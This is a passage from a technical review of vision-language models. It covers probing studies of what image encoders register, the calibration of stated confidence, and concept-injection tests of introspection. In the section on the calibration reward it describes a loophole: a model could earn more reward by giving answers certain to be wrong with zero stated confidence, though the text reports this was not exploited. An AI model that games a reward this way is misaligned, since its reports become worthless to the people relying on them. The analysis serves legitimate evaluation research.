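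Fu and colleagues conclude that the language model is the bottleneck. The experiment supports this, but changing one part of a network can make up for a weakness in another, and training on 5,000 examples also teaches a model what the question means.

*Seeing but Not Believing* reaches a similar conclusion from attention alone. In several families of VLM, the early layers attend mostly to the text, while a few places in the deeper layers attend to the part of the image that holds the evidence, often even when the model's answer is wrong. Attention to a region doesn't show what the model took from it, or that the vectors there held the right answer. Better evidence comes from the paper's intervention, which uses the deep layers' attention to mask the image so that the relevant region stands out. This raised accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without any training.

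### What the direct readout is told

A defender of VLMs could object that Fu and colleagues compared a specialized readout with a general-purpose model. For the matching tasks, the direct readout receives the coordinates of the five points and a rule for comparing them. The VLM receives two pictures pasted into one small image, with circles and letters drawn on top. It has to read the letters, connect them to the circles, and work out what "corresponding" means here before it can compare the points. For depth order, the direct readout had also been trained on rooms with measured distances and only had to compare two averages.

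Some of the 65-point gap on low-level matching probably comes from trouble with the circles and letters that mark the points, rather than from a failure to pass on what the encoder registered. The fine-tuning results fit this reading, since the visible change was in attention to the marked points. A fairer comparison would give both readouts the same labelled examples and the same marked-up picture.

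This objection concerns the cause of the errors, but a person who relies on the VLM's answers gets the errors whatever the cause. It also applies less to some questions, such as what breed a dog is, which don't require decoding circles and letters.

### Dog breeds, counts and positions

*Response Wide Shut?* asks such plainer questions and probes each part of the VLM in turn. It trained linear probes on the average of the encoder's patch vectors, on the same average after the projector, and on the average of the language model's output vectors. It then compared these with the text the VLM wrote. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5, which combines CLIP with a version of Vicuna with 7 billion parameters:

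| Question | Probe on encoder | Probe after projector | Probe on language model's output | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects (15 kinds) | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| Dog breeds (15) | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% |
| Bird species (15) | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.1% | 34.6% |
| Number of objects (1–4) | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Left, right, above or below | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% |

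For common objects, there is little gap between what the image encoder registers and what the model says. For breeds and species, accuracy drops sharply inside the language model, and even a probe on its output vectors recovers little of the information needed to identify them. Fu and colleagues found that image information survives through most of the language model, but they looked at the image positions. Both results would make sense if the information stays at those positions and never reaches the position where the answer forms. InstructBLIP, another VLM, sometimes fails only after the output vectors. On birds, a probe on those vectors was right 60.7% of the time, but only 13.0% of the model's written answers were right.

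The paper attributes the gap to the training data. Only 0.17% of the examples used to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 concern dog breeds, so the language model had little chance to learn how CLIP's vectors represent a breed such as the Pekinese. Increasing the size of LLaVA-NeXT's language model from 7 to 34 billion parameters raised accuracy on breeds from 31.0% to 49.4%, still well below the probe on its encoder, at about 91%.

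The probe also has an advantage here because its labels pair each breed's appearance with its name. A score of 92% shows that CLIP's representations distinguish the breeds, but not that any part of LLaVA-1.5 had connected one of those appearances with the word "Pekinese". Without that connection, the model can't report the breed correctly.

### When the language model does better than the probe

The pattern reverses for questions about position, where LLaVA-1.5's written answers beat the probe on its encoder by 13 points. With a 13-billion-parameter language model, the written answers reached 74.0%. *Response Wide Shut?* concludes that the encoder represents arrangement poorly and the language model compensates.

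A language model cannot recover what the encoder has discarded. It could only guess from patterns in its training, and Vicuna without any image scored just 25.6% on these synthetic scenes. The 74% must therefore have come from information in the encoder's vectors, which the probe probably failed to extract. Averaging over patches obscures where things are, whereas the language model receives every patch separately. LLaVA-1.5 was also trained on spatial arrangement, which about 35% of its fine-tuning examples involve. A language model can thus extract more than a linear probe if its training required the information, but it doesn't always do so. LLaVA-NeXT with 7 billion parameters scored only 37.6%.

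Other failures begin in the encoder. When Fu and colleagues read the encoder's vectors directly, using cosine similarity, SigLIP got 24.8% on object affordance, no better than guessing. So the language model can't be the only cause of the wrong answers there, although cosine similarity is a crude readout and a trained one might find more. In 2024, Shengbang Tong and colleagues traced many VLM errors to blind spots in CLIP. Their benchmark, MMVP, consists of pairs of images with plain visual differences that barely show up in CLIP's vectors.

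### Counting what the model won't state

El-Shangiti and colleagues looked at the place where the answer forms. They showed four VLMs, two from the InternVL2 family and two from Qwen3-VL, pictures of one to nine shapes on a white background, and asked how many there were. At every layer of the language model they recorded the vector at the last position of the question and trained three kinds of probe on it, for

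- the true count,
- the count the model went on to state, and
- whether that statement was wrong.

InternVL2-4B counted correctly in only 34.6% of the pictures in which colours and shapes varied. Yet all but the simplest probes for the true count had F1 scores above 80%, averaged over models and picture sets. These probes peaked in earlier layers than the probes for the stated count, which peaked near the last layer. In this case, the answer is often wrong even though the information is present at the last position.

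Part of the probes' success may come from a shortcut. The shapes were all the same size and didn't overlap, so the total coloured area nearly determines their number. A probe that estimates this area would do well even if nothing in the model counted the shapes. El-Shangiti and colleagues repeated the work on photographs from CountBench, where this shortcut is less available.

If the model holds the true count, why doesn't it state it? El-Shangiti and colleagues suggest that the true count and the stated count lie along different directions in the vector. To compare two probes, they take the main directions in each probe's weights, as the columns of matrices $U_{\text{true}}$ and $U_{\text{stated}}$, and average the singular values of

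$$U_{\text{true}}^\top U_{\text{stated}}.$$

The result is 1 if both probes read the same directions and 0 if the directions are perpendicular. It was close to 0 for the nonlinear probes and higher, but still limited, for the linear ones. This number lacks a baseline. Two probes trained to predict the same count from different random starts might also read different directions, particularly if the vector encodes the count redundantly. On one set of pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 92% of the time, so its two probes had nearly identical labels, and a low similarity there could hardly reflect a conflict between what the model encodes and what it outputs.

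Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, describes a parallel in language models that count words in a text. The logit of each digit $k$ is $u_k \cdot h$, where $u_k$ is the digit's output weights and $h$ is the hidden state. If the count is stored along a direction $d$ that is perpendicular to all the $u_k$, moving $h$ along $d$ changes no digit's logit. Garcia found that the count directions were nearly perpendicular to the digits' weights, with cosines of at most 0.032. This alone proves little, because later layers can rotate a direction before it reaches the output. The attempted repairs are better evidence. Retraining only the weights of nine digits in Qwen3-8B raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose among digits, but lowered it from 7.2% to 0% when the model could write freely. A small adjustment to the model's attention gave 83.1% in free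 writing. The failure therefore seems to lie in how the model routes the count to the output, as well as in the last step, where it computes the logits.

### Steering and asking again

El-Shangiti and colleagues also changed the vector $h$ directly, in InternVL2-1B. If $w_y$ is the probe's weight vector for the true count $y$, and $w_{\hat y}$ the one for the count the model had stated, they added a multiple of

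$$\frac{w_y - w_{\hat y}}{\lVert w_y - w_{\hat y}\rVert}.$$

On the most varied pictures this raised accuracy from about 27% to 46%, while random directions had no effect or lowered it. But computing this direction requires knowing $y$, the right answer. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can change the output, but not that the model had encoded the right count and something kept it from reaching the output. Pushing a model towards "seven" could make it write "seven" whatever count it had encoded. A better test would steer towards the count that the probe reads from $h$, without using $y$.

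The practical method needs no answer key once the error probe has been trained. If the probe estimates at least a 50% chance of error, the VLM is shown the picture again with its first answer and the comment "That's definitely wrong." This method was compared with asking again about every picture, and with asking again about randomly chosen pictures as often as the probe would.

| Model and pictures | First answer | Always ask again | Ask again at random | Ask again when the probe predicts an error |
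|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-4B, varied shapes | 34.6% | 50.9% | 45.7% | 50.2% |
| InternVL2-1B, varied shapes | 26.5% | 23.5% | 24.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, varied shapes | 71.5% | 71.5% | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, photographs | 79.9% | 89.0% | 81.1% | 88.6% |

InternVL2-4B gained 15.6 points, the most in the study, where the average gain was 5.3. This is weak evidence for the probe, because asking again at random already gained 11 points and asking again every time did slightly better than using the probe. The smaller gain of InternVL2-1B is stronger evidence, because asking that model again indiscriminately lowered its accuracy, and only the probe's selection raised it. In a further test on InternVL2-1B, the probe was also better than the entropy of the model's output for deciding when to ask again. Using entropy lowered accuracy on two of the four image sets.

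So the vector at the last position can contain a usable sign that the answer will be wrong, even though the answer itself does not include that sign. It is less clear what the sign consists of. El-Shangiti and colleagues suspect that error probes on the image encoder merely detect crowded pictures, on which VLMs make more mistakes, and probes on the language model could be doing the same. The warning also comes from a probe that the investigator trained on labelled mistakes, and whether a VLM can give such a warning itself is a separate question.

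### Blurring the evidence

A different way to find out whether an answer depends on the image is to damage the relevant part and ask again. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, did this with six VLMs. For the question "Is there a spoon in the image?", one program locates the spoon, another traces its outline, and a third step blurs that region heavily. If $p_k$ is the probability of word $k$ as the start of the answer with the clear image, and $q_k$ with the blurred one, the sensitivity is

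$$\text{VSI} = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The measure is zero if the blur changes nothing. Zhang calls a sample insensitive if the measure is below 0.05, and between 40% and 97% of samples were insensitive, depending on the model and the benchmark. This threshold is not very strict, since a sample still counts as insensitive if the model's probability for "yes" falls from 80% to 66%, which is a considerable change for a calibrated report. In a test on Qwen3-VL-8B, blurring the whole image left only about 6% of samples insensitive, so the model does react to images in general.

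Zhang then took 83 samples on which the output of Qwen3-VL-8B had barely changed, and trained a linear probe on each model's encoder to tell blurred images from clear ones. The probes were right 72–79% of the time. The models' most likely first word changed on 2–11% of the same samples. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first, gets gaps of 0.66 to 0.71, and concludes that the encoder registers the change but the language model's output doesn't reflect it.

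The subtraction exaggerates the gap. A probe that guesses is right 50% of the time, while the rate at which answers change can be 0%, so an encoder that registered nothing would still show a gap of 0.50. These probes scored about 75%, which is what a probe would score if it recognised half of the images with certainty and guessed on the rest. They scored 86–91% on sensitive samples, so the blur was also harder to detect where the answers did not change. The 2% figure is for Qwen3-VL-8B, and the samples had been selected because that model failed to react. For the other five models the figure was 6–11%.

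More importantly, an image encoder can detect a blur without encoding the answer to the question. A blurred spoon may still be recognisable, or the rest of the table setting may give it away, and in either case the answer should stay the same. Many questions in POPE, one of the benchmarks, ask about objects that aren't in the picture. The program that locates objects still marked a region in more than 97% of cases, so it must often have marked something else. If it marked a cup when asked to find a missing spoon, blurring the cup shouldn't change the correct answer of "no".

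Insensitive answers are mostly correct, at least for Qwen3-VL-8B, so insensitivity alone is not a sign that something has gone wrong. On POPE, the model got 10.5% of answers wrong in the fifth of samples to which it was least sensitive, and none wrong in the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, it got 15% wrong in the least sensitive fifth and 25% wrong in the most sensitive. *Response Wide Shut?* suggests that steady answers are not necessarily a good sign either. When noise, blur and snow were added to photographs, the written answers lost less accuracy than the encoder probes, which the paper attributes to how little visual information had reached the answers to begin with.

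Samples are worrying when a model ignores the evidence and assigns a high probability to a wrong answer. On HallusionBench, a collection of misleading charts and illusions, such samples typically made up 25–30% of the fifth to which a model was least sensitive. Zhang also found eleven samples on which three VLMs were all insensitive, confident and wrong, including some where they denied the presence of objects in plain view. The models tend to ignore the evidence on some of the same samples (the rank correlation of their sensitivities averaged 0.40), so asking a second VLM is less of a safeguard than it seems.

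Low sensitivity is a useful warning of errors only for some models and benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, it predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.85 on mathematics questions and 0.87 on science questions, though from only 34 and 46 samples. For LLaVA-1.5 on mathematics questions, the AUROC was 0.29, meaning that more sensitive answers were more likely to be wrong. On the other three benchmarks, the probability of the most likely word was the best predictor of errors in 10 of 18 model-benchmark combinations.

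### Newer and closed models

Vicuna v1.5 dates from 2023, and the newest VLMs in these studies are Qwen3-VL models from 2025 with at most 8 billion parameters. We therefore can't judge what a current VLM can do from the 17% on low-level matching. Higher scores on BLINK or CV-Bench would show that the answers have improved, but measuring how much of what the encoder registers still goes unused requires reading the encoder as well.

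With closed models, only the company can do this. *Response Wide Shut?* left out GPT-4V and Gemini because their internal vectors aren't accessible. An outsider can still blur the woman at the kerb and check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the outsider can't tell whether the encoder didn't register her or the language model didn't use what the encoder registered.

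## Does the confidence a model states match its chance of being right about the image?

A user who can't read a VLM's internal vectors can ask it how sure it is, and it might reply "the road is clear, 90%". To test whether that figure is accurate, researchers check how often answers given with 90% confidence are right. They also compare the stated confidence with two other measures of confidence that don't depend on what the model writes about itself.

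### Three ways to get a number

To measure stated confidence, researchers prompt the model for an answer and a confidence number, and a program extracts the number from the reply. This method can be used with any model, but it depends on the prompt's wording. Ferdous tried three prompts on Qwen2-VL-2B, with five food photographs each. Two of the prompts never produced both an answer and a number. The third always did, but it included a sample reply with a confidence of 85, which may partly explain why the model's numbers stayed close to 90. SmolVLM, the other small VLM in his study, gave a usable number in one of 15 attempts.

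If the model's probabilities for each digit are available, they give a finer reading. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has a language model write "0." and averages over the digit $d$ that could come next:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right).$$

A model that gives 60% probability to 9 and 40% to 5 as the first decimal digit of its stated confidence would print a number above 0.9, but the weighted average of the numbers it could print is 0.79.

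Token probability comes from the answer itself. If the answer consists of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), Ferdous takes the mean of the probabilities the model assigned to them:

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, \text{image and question}).$$

The mean probability of an answer's pieces isn't quite the probability of the answer. If "takoyaki" consists of three pieces with probabilities of 0.5, 1 and 1, the mean is 0.83, although the model had only a 50% chance of writing the word. In free text, a low value may also reflect a choice between wordings, such as "a woman" and "a pedestrian", rather than doubt about the scene. Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems because the answer is a single letter.

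The third source of a confidence estimate is a probe on the model's hidden state, trained on answers that someone has marked right or wrong. The counting study's error probe was of this kind. Because it is trained to predict correctness, such a probe can be calibrated on similar images, but it needs marked mistakes to train on. The estimate also comes from the investigator's probe rather than from anything the model states.

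### Two small models and 100 food photographs

Ferdous's food experiment compared the first two sources on 100 photographs, each with four possible names. It tested the photographs undamaged and with six kinds of damage (compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilting, and shrinking and re-enlarging), each at three severities, for 19 conditions in all. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. The table shows how well the number from each source separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

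| Condition | Wrong answers out of 100 | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Mild compression | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Mild low light | 1 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Severe motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The first three rows provide very little evidence. When only one answer is wrong, the AUROC is the share of the 99 right answers with higher confidence than the wrong one, counting ties as half. A single photograph can therefore move the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.39, worse than guessing, to a perfect 1.00. The confidence intervals are much too narrow in the four conditions where Ferdous calls the advantage of token probability statistically robust because the intervals don't overlap. Each of those conditions has only one wrong answer, and he computed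 the intervals by resampling the same 100 photographs, which can repeat that error but never produce a different one. Severe glare, with 13 errors, is a better test. The intervals there are 0.55 to 0.83 for stated confidence and 0.80 to 0.98 for token probability.

In severe low light, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below chance, but average stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and average token probability by only 0.06. SmolVLM did little better. It got 42% right with an average token probability of 0.84, and its AUROC was 0.54. Ferdous concludes that neither stated confidence nor token probability is safe to rely on in the dark, and recommends checking the image quality first.

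The scoring may partly explain this result. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B again with the same low-light settings, and it got 60% right. He now accepted a bare "Beignets" as an answer, and he warns that scoring only an explicit answer line would understate accuracy. If the first study marked some correct replies as wrong, the model's high confidence in those replies was appropriate. Token probability also fell in the dark in the second study. For a compressed version of the same model, a threshold that accepted 90% of answers on undamaged photographs accepted only 48% in severe low light. Both papers are preprints by one independent researcher who used 100 photographs, so the 22% shouldn't carry much weight until somebody repeats the test.

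### Why temperature scaling made the error larger

Ferdous also fitted a temperature to the stated confidence, using undamaged photographs. The model was underconfident there: its stated confidence was about 90% and its accuracy was 99%. The best temperature was 0.5, which squares the stated odds that an answer is right. This turns 9 to 1 into 81 to 1, or 98.8%, and ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe low light, the model's stated confidence was about 87% and its accuracy was 22%, for an ECE of 0.650. The same correction raised the stated confidence to about 98% and ECE to 0.756.

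Ferdous's explanation is that rescaling a nearly constant number can't add information to it. That explains why the correction didn't help, but not why it did harm. He fitted it where the model was underconfident, so it raised confidence, and then applied it to dark conditions, where the model was already far too confident. A temperature above 1 would have reduced the error there.

### Larger models and other questions

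*Bigger or Cheaper?* compares three versions of Qwen2-VL on the same photographs and 19 conditions. Two of the versions store each weight in four bits to save memory.

| Version | Accuracy | Replies with a usable number | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, full precision | 90.4% | 99% | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| 2 billion, 4-bit | 88.8% | 64% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 7 billion, 4-bit | 93.5% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.98 |

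At 4-bit precision, token probability improved more than stated confidence with the larger model, so the gap between them grew. ECE alone would be misleading in the first row, where it was 0.011 for stated confidence and 0.053 for token probability. Stated confidence scored well there because a model that always says about 90% and is right about 90% of the time is well calibrated. But its stated confidence, like System A's, doesn't help find the errors.

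Token probability is much less reliable on questions harder than naming dishes. Its AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.85, with a median of 0.60, across the 18 combinations of model and benchmark that Zhang tested. On six of his pictures, three VLMs each assigned a probability above 0.99 to a wrong answer.

In *Instinct vs. Reflection*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with token probability in seven models, including GPT-4o, on six multiple-choice benchmarks, and found that the two often differ. A model may state high confidence in an option to which it gives a low token probability. They combine the two signals in a small logistic model, which also takes a measure of their agreement and two measures of how evenly the token probabilities are spread. None of the weights can be negative, so a higher value for any input can't lower the combined estimate. They report better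 calibration than with either signal alone. But fitting the weights requires labelled answers, and the last step shifts all the estimates until their average equals the tested model's accuracy, which is unknown in a new setting.

Studies of language models differ on whether stated confidence or token probability is the better signal. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the result can depend on how the two are compared, even when the answers are the same. An advantage for token probability in one family of vision-language models therefore doesn't show that it is better in general.

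*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) is a realistic test of commercial models. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini named likely skin conditions in 318 cases and rated their confidence from one to five. The average rating for the first diagnosis was 4.1 to 4.2 for every model, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5. The ratings correlated only weakly with how sure three dermatologists had been about the same case (0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude). Diagnoses rated five agreed with the dermatologists 67% of the time for Gemini and 47% for GPT-4o-mini. A five isn't a probability, so these percentages alone don't prove miscalibration, and a case that is hard for a doctor isn't necessarily hard for a model. However, the ratings vary too little to help a patient decide which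 diagnosis to doubt.

The evidence on some newer models is indirect because it comes from text questions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), where models answered questions as agents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, but mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried among other material. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models weren't always better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, and the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, the worst in the study. The Brier score also rewards right answers, so part of that difference comes from accuracy rather than calibration.

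### Rewarding an honest number

Ordinary training doesn't reward a language model for stating the right confidence, but engineers can add such a reward. For example, they can use the Brier score as a penalty. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being right and the model states $c$, the expected penalty is lowest at $c = q$, where it equals $q(1-q)$. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a scoring rule that is also minimized at the true chance to the probabilities a model gives to a set of confidence tokens. If the chance of being right is 0.667, the expected penalty is lowest when the model writes "67%".

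A model can avoid a penalty on confidence alone by giving absurd answers with a confidence of zero. RLCR, a 2025 method for language models, therefore adds a point for a right answer. The reward is $y - (c-y)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states its true chance of being right, $c = q$, the reward averages $q - q(1-q) = q^2$, so answers that are more likely to be right get a higher average reward.

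Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, adapt the idea to images. They argue that a single number hides the source of an error, because a VLM can misread a diagram or reason badly from a correct reading. Their model first describes the image, then reasons and answers, and finally gives two scores from 0 to 10. One score is for what it saw, the other for its reasoning. Rescaled to between 0 and 1, they combine into a harmonic mean:

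$$\Phi = \frac{2\,c_{\text{see}}\,c_{\text{reason}}}{c_{\text{see}} + c_{\text{reason}}}.$$

Scores of 0.2 for seeing and 1 for reasoning give a $\Phi$ of 0.33, where an ordinary average would give 0.6. The formula doesn't follow from the rules of probability. If a model reads 90% of diagrams correctly and reasons correctly from 90% of those readings, it reaches the right answer this way 81% of the time, but scores of 0.9 for each step give a $\Phi$ of 0.9. Training therefore has to adjust the two scores until $\Phi$ matches the model's accuracy.

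Nobody had labelled the descriptions as right or wrong, so Xiao and colleagues needed a substitute target for $c_{\text{see}}$. They measure how much the model's probabilities for the words of its description change when random masking hides 80% of the image, and call this $D$. They also compute the average entropy $H$ of those probabilities. A description counts as certain if it depends heavily on the image (high $D$) and the model hardly wavered between words (low $H$):

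$$S = \ln D - \ln H.$$

They then standardise $S$ within each training batch and map it to a target $\tilde S$ between 0 and 1. In a test on 1,500 captions judged by another AI model, $S$ separated correct from incorrect captions with an AUROC of 0.746. But a description whose $S$ is average for its batch always gets a target of about 0.5, whether most descriptions in the batch are right or wrong. The target can therefore teach the model which descriptions to trust more, but not how often they are true.

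The full reward is

$$R = y - 2(\Phi - y)^2 - 0.4\,(c_{\text{see}} - \tilde S)^2.$$

The factor of 2 partly reopens the loophole. With an honest $\Phi = q$, the first two terms average $q(2q-1)$, which is negative whenever $q$ is below one half. An answer with a 30% chance of being right earns −0.12 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if its stated confidence is zero. Accuracy rose during training, so the models evidently didn't exploit this on a large scale.

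### Results on thirteen benchmarks

Xiao and colleagues trained on 12,000 visual reasoning problems and tested on 13 benchmarks, most of them mathematical.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, original | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, RLCR | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, original | 61.0% | 0.553 | 0.401 |
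| Qwen3-VL-8B, VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.764 | 0.071 |

(For the original 8B model, the paper's text gives an ECE of 0.204, but its results on the 13 benchmarks average 0.401.)

About two thirds of the 4B model's improvement in ECE could have come from higher accuracy alone. If the original model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 94%, and the same confidence with the new accuracy would have left a gap of only 0.21 between the two. RLCR is a fairer comparison because it reached nearly the same accuracy, and VL-Calibration beats it on both confidence measures.

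Having the model give two scores was not enough to improve calibration over RLCR. When training rewarded only the scores' combination, ECE was 0.164, about the same as with RLCR. It fell to 0.121 when $c_{\text{see}}$ had its own target, and to 0.098 when training also penalised the least certain words of a description more heavily after a wrong answer. Combining the scores with a harmonic mean worked better than using an ordinary average, which gave an ECE of 0.145.

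Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested the trained models on two broader collections of visual questions, MM-Vet and GQA. After training, the 4B model's ECE worsened slightly, from 0.317 to 0.352 on MM-Vet and from 0.200 to 0.223 on GQA. The 8B model's ECE improved to 0.344 and 0.246, respectively. AUROC hardly changed for either model. The training seems to have taught the models mostly how reliable they are on problems like those they trained on, so it would be rash to expect an ECE of 0.07 on street scenes.

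### Confidence that ignores the description

Yang and colleagues tested whether the stated confidence depends on what the model has just written. They replaced the description of the image with another one, kept the rest of the reply unchanged, and recorded the probability of each confidence score from 0 to 10. They compared the resulting distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, and counted values up to 0.1 as almost no change. The share of cases with almost no change rose from about 40% for the original 4B model to 82–90% after VL-Calibration. For the 8B model, it rose only from 64–73% to 70–79%.

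Training may have lowered ECE and made the model's confidence less sensitive to wording without disconnecting it from the text it should assess. Yang and colleagues had another VLM write the new descriptions, with instructions to stay consistent with the image and keep the same answer. If both the original and new descriptions are accurate, the model's confidence should stay the same.

The measure is also rough. If a model moves from 90% on the score 9 and 10% on the score 5 to 60% and 40%, its average confidence falls from 0.86 to 0.74, but the measure registers almost no change. A move from 100% on the score 8 to 100% on the score 9 gives the largest possible divergence. The original model also gave one score, while the trained model gave two and Yang and colleagues averaged their divergences, so the results before and after training aren't directly comparable.

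### The image stays in view

The inference has another gap, because the model can still attend to the image when it states its confidence. That confidence could be based directly on the image rather than on the model's own account of it, in which case rewriting the account need not change the confidence.

Yang and colleagues' *Trajectory-Grounding Score* (TGS) comes closer to testing this. The trajectory is everything the model writes before its confidence. One form of the score, TGS-pair, compares correct replies with versions that contain one false element, such as a colour or number in the description, a step in the reasoning, or the answer. It is the model's average confidence with the correct versions minus its average with the false ones. Over ten benchmarks and all three kinds of error, the score went from 0.059 before training to 0.053 after for the 4B model, well within the margin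 of error, and from 0.084 to 0.065 for the 8B model. The 4B model's confidence responded only weakly to errors before training, and there is no clear sign that training made it less responsive.

Some of that weakness is to be expected. When the description contains a false colour, the test reply still gives the correct answer, so there is little reason for confidence in the answer to fall. This doesn't explain the weakness in the trained model's separate score for seeing, which is meant to rate the description, and the scores for false details were the lowest of the three. False answers are the clearest case, because a model that has the image and usually solves the problem should be much less confident in a wrong answer than in the right one. Even if false answers accounted for the entire effect in the trained 8B model, they would lower its confidence by only about 0.2.

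The other form, TGS-self, hides the model's own description and reasoning from it and subtracts the resulting confidence from the normal one. Training took this score from 0.043 to −0.012 for the 4B model and from 0.079 to −0.018 for the 8B model. A perfectly calibrated model would score zero, so values near zero need not mean that the model is blind to the text, as Yang and colleagues interpret them. Suppose a model gets seven of ten questions right. It states 70% confidence on every question without the text, but with the text it states 100% for the seven right answers and 0% for the three wrong ones. The text lets it tell all its right answers from its wrong ones, yet its average confidence is 70% both times. The positive scores before training may only mean that reading its own reasoning made an overconfident model even more confident.

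It seems doubtful that ordinary VLMs base their stated confidence on the image. The stated confidence of Ferdous's model barely changed however badly he damaged the photographs, and Zhang found almost no correlation (−0.08 to 0.05) between stated confidence and how much an answer depended on the relevant part of the image. Training with VL-Calibration made confidence depend more on the image. When Xiao and colleagues removed the images from one set of mathematics problems, the trained 4B model's average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.22, while the original model's fell only from 0.93 to 0.70.

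A missing image is much easier to notice, though, than a woman half hidden by a van. A stricter test would keep the question, description and answer fixed, blur only the part of the picture that decides the answer, and check whether the confidence falls. If it didn't, the model could still have a low ECE, because it might have learned how often it gets each type of question right. Its confidence would then contain no information about the particular image.

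## Can a model tell what it sees from what it only represents internally?

A VLM's report "there is a dog" is a claim about the world, while "I see a dog" also implies that the claim comes from the image. The source matters to anyone who combines the report with other evidence. Suppose there is a pedestrian at a certain crossing 10% of the time, and a genuine sighting multiplies the odds by 36. A planner who reads "I see a pedestrian" then raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:1, or 80%. If the model produced the sentence only because its training captions often put people at crossings, the image contributed nothing and the probability is still 10%.

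People have a similar problem when they can't remember whether they locked the door or only thought about it. Psychologists call the ability to tell perceived things from internally generated ones *reality monitoring*, the title of a 1981 paper by Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye. To test it in a vision-language model, researchers need to know what the model represents besides the image, and the simplest way is to insert a representation themselves.

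### Four criteria for introspection

A model can describe its own internal state correctly by luck or by imitating human talk. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore sets four criteria for introspection:

- *Accuracy*: the description is true.
- *Grounding*: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because it learned to say so in training is accurate but not grounded.
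- *Internality*: the influence doesn't pass through the model's own output. A model that rereads its reply, finds three mentions of the sea and concludes that it has the sea on its mind fails this criterion.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model represents the fact that it is in the state before it says so. If someone stimulates a network until it completes "I am thinking about" with "love", that may be no more than an impulse to write the word.

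Lindsey doesn't demonstrate the fourth criterion directly. He looks for indirect evidence by asking the model whether it detects an unexpected thought, since an impulse to write "love" doesn't by itself make the model answer "yes".

### Concept injection

His method, *concept injection*, combines steering with a question about it:

1. Record the model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about dogs" and subtract the average for other words. The difference is a direction for the concept "dog".
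2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and that some trials are controls.
3. Add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model reads the question and writes its reply.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

The experimenter chose the injected concept and can therefore check the model's answer. Lindsey worked only with text. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named about 20% of the concepts, and it had to report detecting a concept before naming it. None of Anthropic's production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

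Another of his experiments comes close to reality monitoring. He injected a concept over the words of an unrelated sentence, then asked the model either what word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. All the models performed well above chance on both tasks. But after a very strong injection of "dust", Opus 4.1 described a faint speck of dust, as if there were something to look at. Lindsey stresses that failures remain the norm and that nothing like injection happens to models in ordinary use.

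### Six models and a grey square

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, extended the method to images. The model looks at a picture and fills in three fields: the main object it sees, whether a thought was injected (yes or no), and what the thought is. The prompt says that an injected thought is separate from the image. If $\hat v$ is the concept's direction, with length 1, the injection changes an activation vector $h$ to

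$$h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\hat v,$$

so $\alpha = 0.2$ adds a vector one fifth as long as $h$. The researchers add it where the reply begins and at every word the model writes, but not at the image or the question. They count a concept as identified only if the model answers "yes", names the concept as the thought, and doesn't also name it as the object it sees.

They used 150 concepts, all of them things one can picture, and chose each model's layer and strength on 50 of these. With a plain grey image, Google's Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 44.7% of trials and identified the concept in 34.7%. On the 100 concepts that had played no part in choosing the settings, it identified 33.0%. Several controls rule out simple explanations:

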